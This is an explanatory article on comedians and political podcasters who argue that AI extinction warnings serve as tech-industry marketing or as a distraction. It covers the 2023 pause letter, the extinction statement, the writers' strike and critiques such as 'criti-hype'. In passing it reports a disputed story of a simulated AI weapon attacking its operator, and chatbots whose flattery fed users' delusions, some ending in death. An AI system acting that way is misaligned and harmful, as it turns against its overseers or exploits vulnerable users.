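# Comedians and Political Video Essayists Who Call AI Extinction Warnings Tech-Industry Marketing

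## The shows and the warnings they answered

Since 2023, several American comedians and left-leaning commentary shows have told their audiences that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence are hype that serves the companies selling AI. Adam Conover, who spent four years correcting popular misconceptions on cable television, made this argument in a YouTube video in spring 2023. *Some More News*, a satirical news programme, took up the subject that June. In January 2024, Robert Evans, host of the podcast *Behind the Bastards*, released an episode about AI enthusiasts as something close to a cult. All of them were speaking amid the rush of money and publicity that followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, and a run of public statements in which AI researchers and company heads said the technology might end in catastrophe.

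An extinction warning is a public claim that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people. Critics make two complaints about such warnings. The marketing charge is that they work as advertising for AI companies, since a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. This can be true even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. The distraction charge is that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI does now. A critic can make either charge alone, but critics tend to make both. Conover combined them in his video, calling the fear of superintelligent machines a "tech bro fantasy" meant to distract people from what companies were really doing.

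### Three shows from two comedy websites

Conover joined the humour site CollegeHumor as a sketch writer and performer in 2012. The cable channel truTV turned his web series there into *Adam Ruins Everything*, which ran for 65 episodes between 2015 and 2019. He played a know-it-all who annoys everyone he corrects. Netflix released his series about the federal government, *The G Word*, in 2022. He also has a YouTube channel and, since 2019, a podcast called *Factually!*, billed on Apple's *Adam Conover* page as an "investigative comedy interview podcast". His degree is in philosophy, and he has described himself as the only member of his family without a Ph.D. On AI, he popularises other people's research.

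He canvassed and raised money for Nithya Raman's successful run for the Los Angeles City Council in 2020, and he sits on the board of the Writers Guild of America West, the screenwriters' union. In 2025 he released a video promoting World Network, a cryptocurrency project, then apologised and said he would take no more of its money. The promotion was awkward given his complaints about tech marketing, but it has no bearing on whether those complaints are right.

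*Some More News* grew out of *Some News*, a short topical segment that Cody Johnston presented at the humour site Cracked. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Cody Johnston*, Cracked's parent company cut the site's video department in December 2017 and laid off Johnston along with 24 others. He and the producer Katy Stoll then raised money from viewers and relaunched the programme early in 2018. The makers call it "always fair, always well-researched, but most importantly, always entertaining". It is plainly left-wing. PodcastOne, which publishes the audio version, carries an episode on why conservative comedy is so poor, and the show introduced another episode by describing a Supreme Court voting-rights ruling as the fulfilment of Chief Justice John Roberts's "lifelong dream".

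Some More News' main AI episode of 2023, *What Are The Real Dangers Of A.I.?*, came out on 14 June and runs 57 minutes. According to its published description, Johnston covers the hype around AI, corporations' eagerness to save money with it, and "the theory among some rich people that it's going to destroy civilization". Attributing the theory to rich people is already a large part of the argument.

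Evans is a journalist. He too worked at Cracked, as an editorial manager, and later reported on extremism for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. Since 2018 he has hosted *Behind the Bastards*, a biographical podcast about what he calls the worst people in history, and he runs the podcast network Cool Zone Media for the broadcaster iHeartMedia. Strange Matters' profile of him, *Buy Boltcutters!*, is subtitled "Robert Evans and journalism as activism" and opens at the Black Lives Matter protests in Portland, Oregon, which he covered in 2020. He later joined a class-action suit against the city over police use of force. Early in the Behind the Bastards episode *Tech Bros Have Built A Cult Around AI* (2024), he states his premise that much of the conversation and fandom around AI has more or less turned into a cult.

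Evans, Johnston and Stoll hosted a politics podcast together from 2019 to 2022. The guest on Evans's AI episode works at Dropout, which grew out of CollegeHumor. Conover started at CollegeHumor and still appears on Dropout. Because of these ties, the fact that all three shows tell much the same story about AI should count for less than three independent judgments would.

### Scripts and conversations

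Conover's 2023 video and the *Some More News* episode are both scripted video essays, in which a presenter delivers a prepared argument to camera, usually with news clips, graphics and jokes. *Some More News* credits its voting-rights episode to a team including a director, a producer, an editor, a graphics artist, a head writer and one person who both researched and wrote it. The makers posted a list of sources with the AI episode and sold advertising in it for a mattress cover, a VPN, a CBD product and a nutrition powder.

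In interview episodes of *Factually!*, Conover talks with an expert, who makes most of the factual claims. A host can push back but can't check a figure mid-conversation, and his main editorial decision is choosing the guest. The show is therefore responsible for mistakes in a script, which it had time to catch, while responsibility for a mistake in an interview lies primarily with the person who made it. Viewers may not make this distinction, particularly when Conover presents both formats on the same channel.

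*Behind the Bastards* falls between these forms, mixing prepared argument with improvised conversation. Evans reads a script he has researched, and a guest who has not seen it reacts. In the AI episode, he quotes at length from a *New Yorker* article on the psychology of cults, and he and his guest break off to joke about a gadget maker's attempt to order a pizza by voice.

### What happened in spring 2023

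OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022. Harrison Dupré's *Video Brutally Takes Down the AI Hype Wave* described how, within months, industries from insurance to therapy were hurrying to put AI into whatever they could, and companies with no discernible product were raising millions by mentioning it. The article, published on the technology site Futurism, covered Conover's 25-minute video "A.I. is B.S." Conover mainly criticized the rush to profit from AI, and he presented the fear of a machine takeover as one more part of the sales pitch.

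The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living computer scientists and the founder of the Mila research institute in Quebec, co-signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Elon Musk also signed. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute later counted 31,810 signatures.

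The letter was narrower and less apocalyptic than people often remember. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted at the end of March, explained that the institute was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on sale. The word "extinction" does not occur in the letter. The letter's four questions concern propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and losing control of civilisation. Half of these would suit an episode of *Some More News*, as would several of the demands that follow, including liability for harm caused by AI, a regulator with real powers, and public money to help institutions cope with economic disruption.

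The other half of the list involves two terms, superintelligence and alignment. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Nobody claimed in 2023 to have built it. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and the people who give extinction warnings mostly fear a superintelligence that nobody has managed to align. The letter barely uses either term. It includes "aligned" in a list of desired qualities for AI systems, and "superintelligence" appears only in the notes, as a book title. The institute was blunter in September 2025, when it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

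The notes to the 2023 letter cite, among other works, the 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. That paper is a founding text for many of the people who think extinction warnings are nonsense. It belongs to AI ethics research, which studies the present harms of AI, such as bias, labour exploitation, surveillance and misinformation. The letter presents that research and the worry about runaway machines as parts of one case, while the comedians treat them as rivals.

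A warning that explicitly named extinction came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the centre said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts took them seriously. The statement gives no probability of extinction, doesn't explain how it would happen and proposes no law, which made it easy for people who disagreed about all three to sign.

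The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three companies building the systems in question. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. More than a hundred professors of AI signed, as did people with no obvious stake in the industry's success, including the climate writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. Meta's leaders did not sign, though Meta was also building large AI models.

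The marketing charge comes naturally to a reader who looks first at the company heads, but the professors make it harder to sustain, or at least it then requires an explanation of why so many people with no product to sell would help with the advertising. Comedians were not the first to make the charge. The Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy in the rest of the headline to *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the same day. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, answered the distraction charge in advance, saying in the press release that governments and industry should grapple with misinformation and malicious use of AI as well as with the threat to human existence. That is easy to say, and whether people can pay attention to both is an empirical question.

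*Some More News* published its AI episode fifteen days later.

### The writers' strike

Conover had a more personal reason to think about AI that spring. The Writers Guild was about to negotiate a new three-year contract with the Hollywood studios, and he was on its negotiating committee. *Written By*, the guild's magazine, reports that members watched ChatGPT's arrival with "grim anticipation", since studios were already looking for ways to give fewer writers more work. WNYC's *Adam Conover Explains How Streaming Impacts TV Writers* (2023) reported that members voted in mid-April to authorise a strike, with 97.85 per cent in favour. The guild's 11,500 members walked out on 2 May.

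AI was one of many grievances in the 2023 writers' strike. The Writers Guild of America's *WGA Negotiations* (2023), a chart of proposals and replies as they stood the day before the walkout, has a single row on AI. The guild wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting scripts, from serving as source material, and from being trained on writers' work covered by the contract. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. Most of the chart concerns pay, staffing and residuals, the fees writers earn when a programme is shown again. The guild estimated that its proposals were worth about $429 million a year to writers and the studios' offer about $86 million. Time also listed pay and residuals as the guild's top priorities.

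Conover's quarrel with the studios also started with pay. He told Jacobin's *Adam Pickets Everything* (2023) about a 2020 planning meeting for *The G Word*, where a fellow producer was pleased to report that Netflix productions of their kind had no minimum pay for writers and could hire and fire them by the day. Conover, who was both an executive producer on the show and a union writer, said his blood ran cold. In the Writers Guild of America's *Meet the Negotiating Committee*, he gives the problems of comedy and variety writers as his first reason for joining the committee and does not mention AI. By July he was arguing more broadly, in Crooked Media's *The Strike to Keep Hollywood Human, with Adam Conover* (2023), about what Silicon Valley's ethos had done to people who work in entertainment. TheWrap's *Adam Conover Remembers When WGA Negotiations Kicked Into Gear* called him an unofficial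 leader of the strike, or at least a public face of it.

Conover plainly had a stake in how the public thought about AI, though it is less clear which way that should have biased him. A negotiator who wants protection from a machine might emphasize its powers, but Conover was telling his viewers that the technology was broken and the promises were lies.

The contract that ended the strike suggests how the two positions fit together. According to Writers Guild of America West's *Know Your Rights*, AI is not a writer under the contract, a company cannot require a writer to use AI, and a company must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. A company also cannot give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. Without that last rule, a studio could pay the lower fee even if the screenplay were terrible, because it would only need pages it could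 call a first draft.

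## What the shows say about the companies' motives

Conover bases "A.I. is B.S." on a distinction between two meanings of "AI". One is a decades-old field of computer science in which he grants that researchers have made major strides. The other is what he calls "the marketing term AI", which tech companies attach to "barely functional products" to push up their stock price. In lines from the video that Harrison Dupré quotes, Conover says they do this because a tech company can't just be profitable, but has to convince investors that it owns a disruptive technology that will let it dominate a whole industry.

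His targets include Tesla's Autopilot and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and he jokes that an insurer's AI billing department will soon turn down your claim to see its AI therapist. He says the hype has left people worried that a superintelligent machine is about to arrive. He argues that this fear is "designed to distract you" from the companies lying about "broken tech", tricking people into using worse versions of things they already have, and stealing other people's work.

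"Designed" is a strong word, since it means somebody set out to cause the fear. Conover's account of investors explains why a company would exaggerate how good its chatbot is, but not why it would also warn investors that a later model might kill them. Harrison Dupré offers an explanation herself, remarking that buzz about a technology grows when the people promoting it say it could destroy the world as well as change it. The marketing charge depends on that claim, which a newspaper columnist developed at length the same spring.

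### Why a company would frighten its customers

In *Afraid of AI?*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 31 March 2023, technology columnist Brian Merchant asked why OpenAI's executives kept saying in public that their own product worried them. Altman had said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had said that it would at some point be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with its models. OpenAI had also just released a paper, written with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, which estimated that about 19 per cent of jobs would see at least half of their tasks exposed to language models. Merchant argued that the warnings helped sell the product. He thought that OpenAI, unlike most companies, would not lose customers this way, because it was selling "the fearsome power that your service promises".

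He saw two benefits. First, curious people would want to try a service that might unravel the world. Second, the warnings could help sell AI to large companies, a duller benefit but one he thought was worth more. OpenAI was unlikely to earn most of its money from individuals paying $20 a month. It was probably counting on large corporate customers and more partnerships like its $10 billion deal with Microsoft, so it had to convince managers that a great upheaval was coming and that their firms would survive only if they bought its technology.

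Merchant had a historical precedent for this second benefit. David Noble, a historian of technology, studied the wave of factory automation in the 1970s and 1980s and found that managers' fear of missing out drove much of it. If they believed a labour-saving machine was so good that their competitors were bound to buy it, they bought it too, whether or not it turned out to be useful. Merchant suspected that OpenAI's paper on jobs would affect managers in the same way. He quoted Dan Greene, a professor of information studies, who complained that its authors had used the new tool "to tell its own fortune".

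This is a good account of how fear sells automation, but the fear is mostly not of extinction. Noble's managers were afraid of their competitors. None of the three OpenAI statements that Merchant began with mentions human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety did not publish its one-sentence warning until two months later. A forecast that AI will take over half the tasks in a fifth of all jobs directly helps a salesman talking to a manager, while a forecast that AI may kill the manager helps only if the manager takes it as a sign that the product is powerful. Merchant called both kinds of statement "apocalyptic", and many later versions of the marketing charge also fail to distinguish between them.

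Merchant also wrote that a company that really believed it had built something ultra-powerful, and wanted to be responsible with it, wouldn't bolt it onto a search engine that billions of people can use. OpenAI had recently stopped sharing technical details, saying its newest product was too powerful to fall into the wrong hands, but it was selling access to that product to anyone who would pay. Altman argued that OpenAI should release its systems early so that it could make mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low". Merchant replied that OpenAI was in effect asking people to trust a company that hoped to take in $1 billion the following year.

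The inconsistency is real, but it is weaker evidence about sincerity than it looks, because an executive who is truly frightened but expects a rival to release the same thing within months might behave exactly as Altman did. When Hendrix (2023) asked Merchant about the column three weeks later, in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, Merchant said he could not tell whether the strategy was fully conscious. He guessed that it had at least become a habit, in which someone at the company makes an apocalyptic pronouncement, it earns another news cycle, Elon Musk says that somebody must stop this, and the attention grows. By then, he thought, the people at OpenAI had to be aware to some extent of what they were doing.

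This version is harder to answer than Conover's because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. A company can reward its most alarming spokesman with airtime and capital without anyone planning it, and he can sincerely believe what he says. Hendrix suggested that the warnings can also help a company raise money, because it can tell investors that it needs more both to develop the technology and to make it safe.

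He then argued the other side, saying that OpenAI had published papers on disinformation and jobs and had gone out of its way to explain the dangers of its technology, whereas social media executives had admitted to theirs only after two decades and many subpoenas. He asked whether this wasn't what people want technology firms to do. Merchant agreed that OpenAI deserved some credit, but the timing bothered him, because the direst claims and the new secrecy had both arrived just as the company stood to make the most money.

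### Two episodes in one week of June

By the middle of June 2023 both Johnston and Evans had taken up the subject. The only evidence available here for the *Some More News* episode of 14 June is its one-sentence published description. It describes corporations "desperate" to save money with AI, much like Merchant's managers. The episode's title, which asks what the "real" dangers are, implies that the rich people's theory about the end of civilisation isn't one of them. But the description does not say that anybody spreads the theory to sell something, and rich people can hold a silly belief without having anything to sell. On this evidence, Johnston made the distraction charge, but it is unclear whether he also made the marketing charge.

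Evans's view is easier to establish because a full transcript exists. The day after Johnston's episode came out, he released *The AI Con* (2023), an episode of It Could Happen Here, a second podcast he helps present. Talking with his colleagues Garrison Davis and James Stout, he began with two widely reported stories: the open letter, whose signatories, as he put it, wanted laws to stop AI from ending the world, and a report that an AI weapon had attacked its operator in a Pentagon simulation. Evans said that no such test had taken place. He explained that some Air Force planners had sat around a table discussing what might go wrong if they built such a weapon, and one of them had suggested that it might attack its operator.

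To explain why stories like these spread, he divided the work of big technology companies into three jobs. Some people improve existing products a little each year. Others work on long shots, such as a first tablet computer. The rest are con men, and he thought every major company in the industry was run by one. He used the term more loosely than "fraud" and applied it to Steve Jobs, whose promises worked out because Apple's engineers could more or less deliver them. His example of a con man whose engineers couldn't deliver was Elizabeth Holmes, who had promised a revolution in blood tests and had just gone to prison.

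Evans's main example was Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. By his recollection, investors had valued it at about $4 billion on annualised revenue of around $10 million. He read out a Forbes account of how the founder had raised $100 million in six days. A partner at one of the investing firms had told the magazine that they did not know exactly what the software would be used for, only that it was "truly transformative". Evans took this to mean that the investors were so impressed by the software that they assumed it must be profitable.

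The example shows that investors will pay for an impression of power, but fear played no visible part in it. Stable Diffusion draws pictures, and nobody in the story was afraid that it would end the world. The one alarmed person Evans mentioned was Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress, who had complained that people were using it to make pornography and pictures of beaten women. Those are present harms, and her complaint did not help the company's sales pitch.

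Evans connected doom to money more generally. He said the same hype machine was promoting both the idea that AI might become a god-king and destroy everyone and the idea that it would help people create more art than ever before. He wondered what would happen if both stories were false and AI just made the internet worse by filling search results with junk. He thought the hype came from desperation. Smartphones had saturated their market, returns from social media were shrinking, and cryptocurrency had been a disaster. Investors still expected the kind of growth that social media had once given them, so the industry needed AI to be the next big thing.

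He expected the disappointment to set in within six months to a year. But seven months later, on *Behind the Bastards*, he told listeners that "all of the free money right now is going to AI".

His version of the distraction charge is odd because it is really a complaint about news coverage in general. Smoke covered New York on the day he recorded, and he twice offered it as the sort of thing people should worry about instead of killer AI, but AI companies had nothing to do with the smoke. Stout pointed out that people *were* talking about it, because the people who decide what to talk about live in New York.

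### Evans among the believers

Evans aims the first of the *Behind the Bastards* episodes of January 2024 mainly at people who promise that AI will be wonderful, rather than at those who warn of extinction. He had just been to the Consumer Electronics Show, the technology industry's annual fair in Las Vegas, and much of Behind the Bastards' *Part One* (2024) concerns what he heard there and what he had read by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has put more money into AI start-ups than almost anyone.

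Andreessen is an accelerationist, meaning he wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes restraints on it. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that could have saved people is a form of murder. Evans compared this with Scientology, whose followers also believe they have a technology that will solve the world's problems, and who once declared their opponents fair game. He asked what people who believe that slowing AI down is murder will think they may do to those who slow it. He also said that some members of effective accelerationism, an online movement, admit that AI might kill everyone and think that would be worth it if machines carry consciousness to the stars.

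These people are nearly the opposite of those who signed the extinction statement. The signatories want governments to treat the danger as a priority, while Andreessen thinks any delay is lethal. Evans's theory of motive only partly covers the two camps. He thought the people at the very top of the AI companies were "pretty cynical, realistic human beings", and that the true believers were further down or outside. Altman, he said, needs the public to see human-level AI as inevitable so that OpenAI can have the largest possible stock-market flotation. Venture capital for technology companies had collapsed in the months before ChatGPT came out, and putting "AI" on a product was a ritual to bring the money back.

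The sales pitch Evans describes does use fear, in a form that Merchant would recognise. At the fair, a Google vice-president told the audience that they were missing out if they weren't using AI. Alexandru Costin, a vice-president at Adobe, said the biggest risk of generative AI was not using it. Evans called this a cult's recruiting method, which makes people feel insecure and then offers them safety inside the group. He also thought Altman was playing on fears of climate change, cancer and war. In those cases AI is presented as the solution, and a company can sell it that way without warning that AI might also be a threat.

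The extinction warning comes up only once, in contrast to more immediate harms. Nikki Pope, a lawyer at the chip maker Nvidia who had studied bias in the justice system, said at the fair that an AI that treats one group much worse than another is "an existential threat to that group". Evans took her to mean that an AI going crazy and killing everybody was less realistic than harms already certain to come. Pope also cited internal Nvidia research in which consumers trusted brands less once the brands used AI. If that finding is right, frightening the public could hurt AI companies, and they would benefit from frightening other companies instead.

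Only a description is available for *Part Two* of Behind the Bastards as well. In it, Evans promises to tell how "tech weirdo's recreated Hell using AI" and how he annoyed a vice-president at Google. Both parts adapt an article he wrote for Rolling Stone. The reading list published with *Part One* includes a piece on "TESCREAL", an acronym for a group of futurist movements. The group includes effective altruists, many of whom fear AI, and transhumanists and others who look forward to merging with it. Anyone who accepts that grouping will see less difference between Andreessen and the people he is arguing with, and may think that an attack on one also counts against the other.

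### The argument in four premises

Put together, the shows and Merchant supply most of a single argument.

1. A warning that a product could end the world is also a boast about what the product can do. Merchant says so outright. Evans comes close in "The AI Con", when he puts promises of doom and promises of plenty in the same hype machine. In the lines quoted from Conover's video the idea is at most implied.

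2. A reputation for power brings in money. Conover says this about investors, Merchant about corporate customers, and Evans about both, on each of his podcasts.

3. Frightened governments will turn to the leading companies for help with writing the rules, and the rules will suit those companies. Neither "The AI Con" nor part one of the *Behind the Bastards* episodes contains this claim, and neither do the quoted lines of Conover's video or the description of Johnston's.

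4. People who are worrying about superintelligence are not looking at what AI companies do now. Conover and Merchant both say this in so many words. Evans says it about killer AI and smoke in 2023 and about killer AI and bias in 2024. Johnston's title suggests it.

The third premise describes regulatory capture, in which firms shape the laws meant to restrain them to their own advantage. People who make the marketing charge often rely on this premise, but it does not appear in Evans's two transcripts. The nearest thing to it is a remark Merchant made to Hendrix. He said that OpenAI had gone from talking about democratising AI to presenting its staff as "the safe stewards in the Citadel", the only people fit to build the technology and also the ones who would profit most from it. A company that talks like this is asking for a privileged position, but it could do so without any law.

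The distraction charge depends only on the fourth premise. Even if extinction warnings never earned a company a dollar, they could still crowd out news about bias and stolen work. The marketing charge depends on both the first and second premises, and the first is the doubtful one. Nobody in these episodes gives an example of an investor or customer who paid more because a company had said its product might kill people. Their examples are of people who paid because a product looked impressive or because they were afraid of falling behind.

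### Critics who believe the brochure

The suspicion that alarm can work as advertising is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and so helps to spread them. The critic agrees with the company about what the product can do, but calls it terrifying instead of amazing.

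Many critics of social media warned that platforms such as Facebook could manipulate anybody into buying or believing anything, which was almost what the platforms were telling advertisers. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applies the same point to AI. It argues that alarm about AI's magical powers "supports OpenAI's sales pitch", because future employees and investors are strongly attracted to a machine that can become a superintelligence.

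The most awkward problem for the marketing charge is that many professors who signed the extinction statement had no product to sell. The idea of criti-hype explains how a professor with no part in the marketing could believe what a company says about its future systems, become frightened, and give the company free publicity by saying so. This explanation works only if the company's claims are inflated. If its technology really could become dangerous, a critic who repeats the warning is passing on accurate information, even if the company welcomes it. Calling a warning criti-hype therefore assumes something about how capable AI is or will be. Conover thinks chatbots are glorified autocorrect, but he needs this to be true of later systems as well.

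*Techdirt* extends the charge to people outside the companies. It argues that Altman at least uses apocalyptic marketing to sell an actual product, while for others the panic itself is the product and the source of their income. Its two examples are Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. This test is too broad, because it also covers podcasters who sell advertising on episodes about AI hype. They too earn a living from a view of AI, and that would be a poor reason to ignore them.

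Vinsel has since directed the complaint at academics who share the comedians' politics. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 piece in which he laments that progressive researchers publicly denounce the harms and injustices of technology but choose to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet and which is not causing the harm. This repeats the charge of distraction, except that the distraction is now hype itself, which takes up people's time even when they are debunking it.

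### Later versions of the charge

By 2024 the marketing charge was familiar enough for a journalist to raise in passing. *Apocalypse Not* (2024), a newsletter from The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, noted that Altman has a vested interest in making his technology sound "Really Powerful" and asked whether his grander statements were just marketing. It also suggested a rival explanation unrelated to money, that technology executives love talking about the end times just as everyone else does, from ancient civilisations to Hollywood producers.

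The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* has the same title as Evans's 2023 episode, described AI's boosters and its doomers as flip sides of the same coin in an interview with KQED. Evans had suggested something similar when discussing the hype machine.

A more pointed essay, fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs*, followed in December 2025. The science video-maker Hank Green, who has a large audience of his own, had interviewed Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Green gave the extinction warning the sympathetic hearing that Conover and Johnston had refused it, and the essayist recalls watching in disbelief. The essay opens with a remark by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, that people are using a "ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem regulation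 needs to solve. Her remark brings regulation into the argument, though not quite in the form of the third premise. A legislature preoccupied with extinction may fail to write any rules about bias or surveillance, and the companies would gain from this without drafting any rules themselves.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, dislikes the warnings about as much as Conover does. *Dear AI Companies* calls them "doom trolling" and asks the companies to stop. But Newport disagrees with Conover about motive, and has come close to the opposite conclusion about whom the warnings served. According to a published summary of an episode of his podcast, Deep Questions with Cal Newport, he traces the apocalyptic talk to communities in and around Silicon Valley that had worried about human extinction for years, and treats it as the founders' own view of the world, not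 necessarily a calculated sales technique. According to the same summary, the talk seemed to be bad for business, and company heads began to drop it when they had to prepare for stock-market flotations and win over a hostile public.

Evans still uses the cult comparison, but he now gives the chatbot the leader's role. A two-part *Behind the Bastards* series in spring 2026 covered people who had developed delusions while talking to chatbots. According to the published summary of Behind the Bastards' *Part Two* (2026), released on 7 May, the hosts blamed design choices made to keep users engaged, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations and its readiness to flatter. In the resulting conversations, people are isolated and told that they are special, much as they would be by a cult recruiter, and in extreme cases the conversations had ended in murder and suicide. This could happen without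 anyone intending it, since Evans explains in another episode on the subject that a chatbot produces a cult leader's phrases because, in the text it learned from, such phrases are often "appropriate ways to finish the sentences". He still explains chatbots in terms of autocorrect, but in 2023 he had described them as a novelty that most people played with for a while and put down.

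## The researchers the shows interview

Conover is the only one of the three hosts who regularly interviews AI researchers. Earwolf released *The Real Problem with A.I. with Emily Bender* on 21 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT and ten months before the writers' strike. According to the published description, he and Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, discussed why people should resist being impressed by big tech's promises, and how belief in the "fantasy of A.I." could be worse than the reality. That is close to the thesis of "A.I. is B.S.", so Conover had heard the argument before the strike, though the strike may also have influenced his opinions about AI.

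### The guest list

| Guest | Field | On *Factually!* | View of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | Linguistics | June 2022, April 2023 | Rejects it and calls the warnings a form of hype |
| Timnit Gebru | Computer science | April 2023 | Rejects it and blames the ideology behind it |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive science | Undated | Thinks extinction unlikely, but fears lesser catastrophes |
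| Ed Zitron | Journalism | July 2024, February 2025 | Rejects it, because he thinks the technology is too limited |
| Arvind Narayanan | Computer science | October 2024, March 2026 | Thinks the forecasts have no sound basis |
| Sayash Kapoor | Computer science | October 2024, March 2026 | Same as Narayanan, his co-author |
| Kashmir Hill | Journalism | March 2025 | Unknown; her subject was facial recognition |
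| Karen Hao | Journalism | May 2025 | Critical; her subject was AI companies' quasi-religious beliefs |
| Steven Adler | AI safety, formerly at OpenAI | December 2025 | Takes it seriously |
| Ethan Mollick | Management | December 2025 | Thinks catastrophe gets too much attention |
| Jason Koebler | Journalism | Undated | Unknown; his subject was AI-generated junk |

By this count, one guest in eleven holds that extinction risk is serious. The table includes each guest up to March 2026 whose episode title or description makes AI the main subject. It leaves out Conover's solo monologues. Two dated episode lists, Headgum's *Factually! with Adam Conover* and Earwolf's *Factually! with Adam Conover*, cover late February to early July 2025 and late November 2025 to late February 2026. For other months, the count relies on individual episode pages, so it may miss a guest.

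A guest counts as taking the risk seriously if they have said publicly that AI might end humanity and have treated this as a reason to act. Adler qualifies. When he announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, he wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him, and wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to need retirement savings. Marcus is a borderline case because he signed the 2023 pause letter but has generally put the chance of literal extinction low. A looser test that included Marcus would make the count two in eleven. Keeping the stricter test but excluding Hill and Koebler, who came to talk about other things, would make it one in nine.

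Four of the eleven interviewees are journalists. Everyone who has appeared a second time (Bender, Zitron, Narayanan and Kapoor) is sceptical of AI extinction warnings, though not all for the same reason.

### The stochastic parrot

Bender's second appearance was with Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team. Headgum's *A.I. and Stochastic Parrots with Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru* billed them as having written a famous paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which they published with two colleagues in 2021. Gebru lost her job in a dispute over the paper, because Google wanted her to withdraw it or take its employees' names off it. She says the company fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

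"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked whether language models can be too big. It objected to the energy that training consumes and pointed out that the people likely to suffer most from climate change are the least likely to benefit from the models. It argued that text scraped from the web over-represents the people who post the most, so a model trained on it picks up their prejudices, and that no one can properly check a collection of that size. It also warned that readers would mistake fluent text for the work of someone who meant it.

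The parrot is a metaphor for this last problem. As Bender explained in autumn 2025, in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a word has a form (its spelling and sound) and a meaning (what somebody uses it to talk about). Fluent speakers almost always meet the two together, so they have trouble keeping them apart. A language model models which bits of words go with which other bits in a large body of text. Run repeatedly, it produces likely next words. "Stochastic" refers to probability, so the model does not put words in a random order. But it has no access to what anyone used the words to mean, and readers supply the meaning themselves.

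People did this with far cruder programs. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, swapped pronouns and added stock phrases, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Bender explains in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) why ELIZA's best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. A therapist of a certain school can keep a conversation going with almost no knowledge of the world, so Weizenbaum did not have to build that knowledge into the program.

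"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) warned that language models could produce text good enough to fool people, so its argument doesn't require the models to be useless. Nor did it set out to show that no future AI could be dangerous. Conover's "glorified autocorrect" joke encourages viewers to conclude that AI can't hurt us because it doesn't understand. That inference goes beyond the paper and is doubtful, since a program that can act on a computer has effects there whether or not it means anything by its output.

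Bender says she and her colleagues had worried about readers who come across synthetic text without knowing what it is, but did not foresee that people would happily read it while knowing. She was also surprised that some people took "stochastic parrot" as an insult, since an insult needs something capable of being insulted. Altman posted in 2022 that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender thinks he was minimising what it is to be human in order to claim that his system is as good as a person. She attributes a good deal of harm to minimising people in this way. For example, a school that thinks teaching consists of the words a teacher outputs will think it can replace the teacher.

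### One term for many machines

Conover distinguishes AI the research field from AI the marketing term, and he is less critical of the field than Bender, who says the term "artificial intelligence" was marketing from the start. John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. He needed a label that would tie together several unrelated problems, appeal to a funder and distinguish his group from the rival field of cybernetics. The proposal rested on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Bender says McCarthy and his colleagues avoided having to support this claim by calling it a conjecture.

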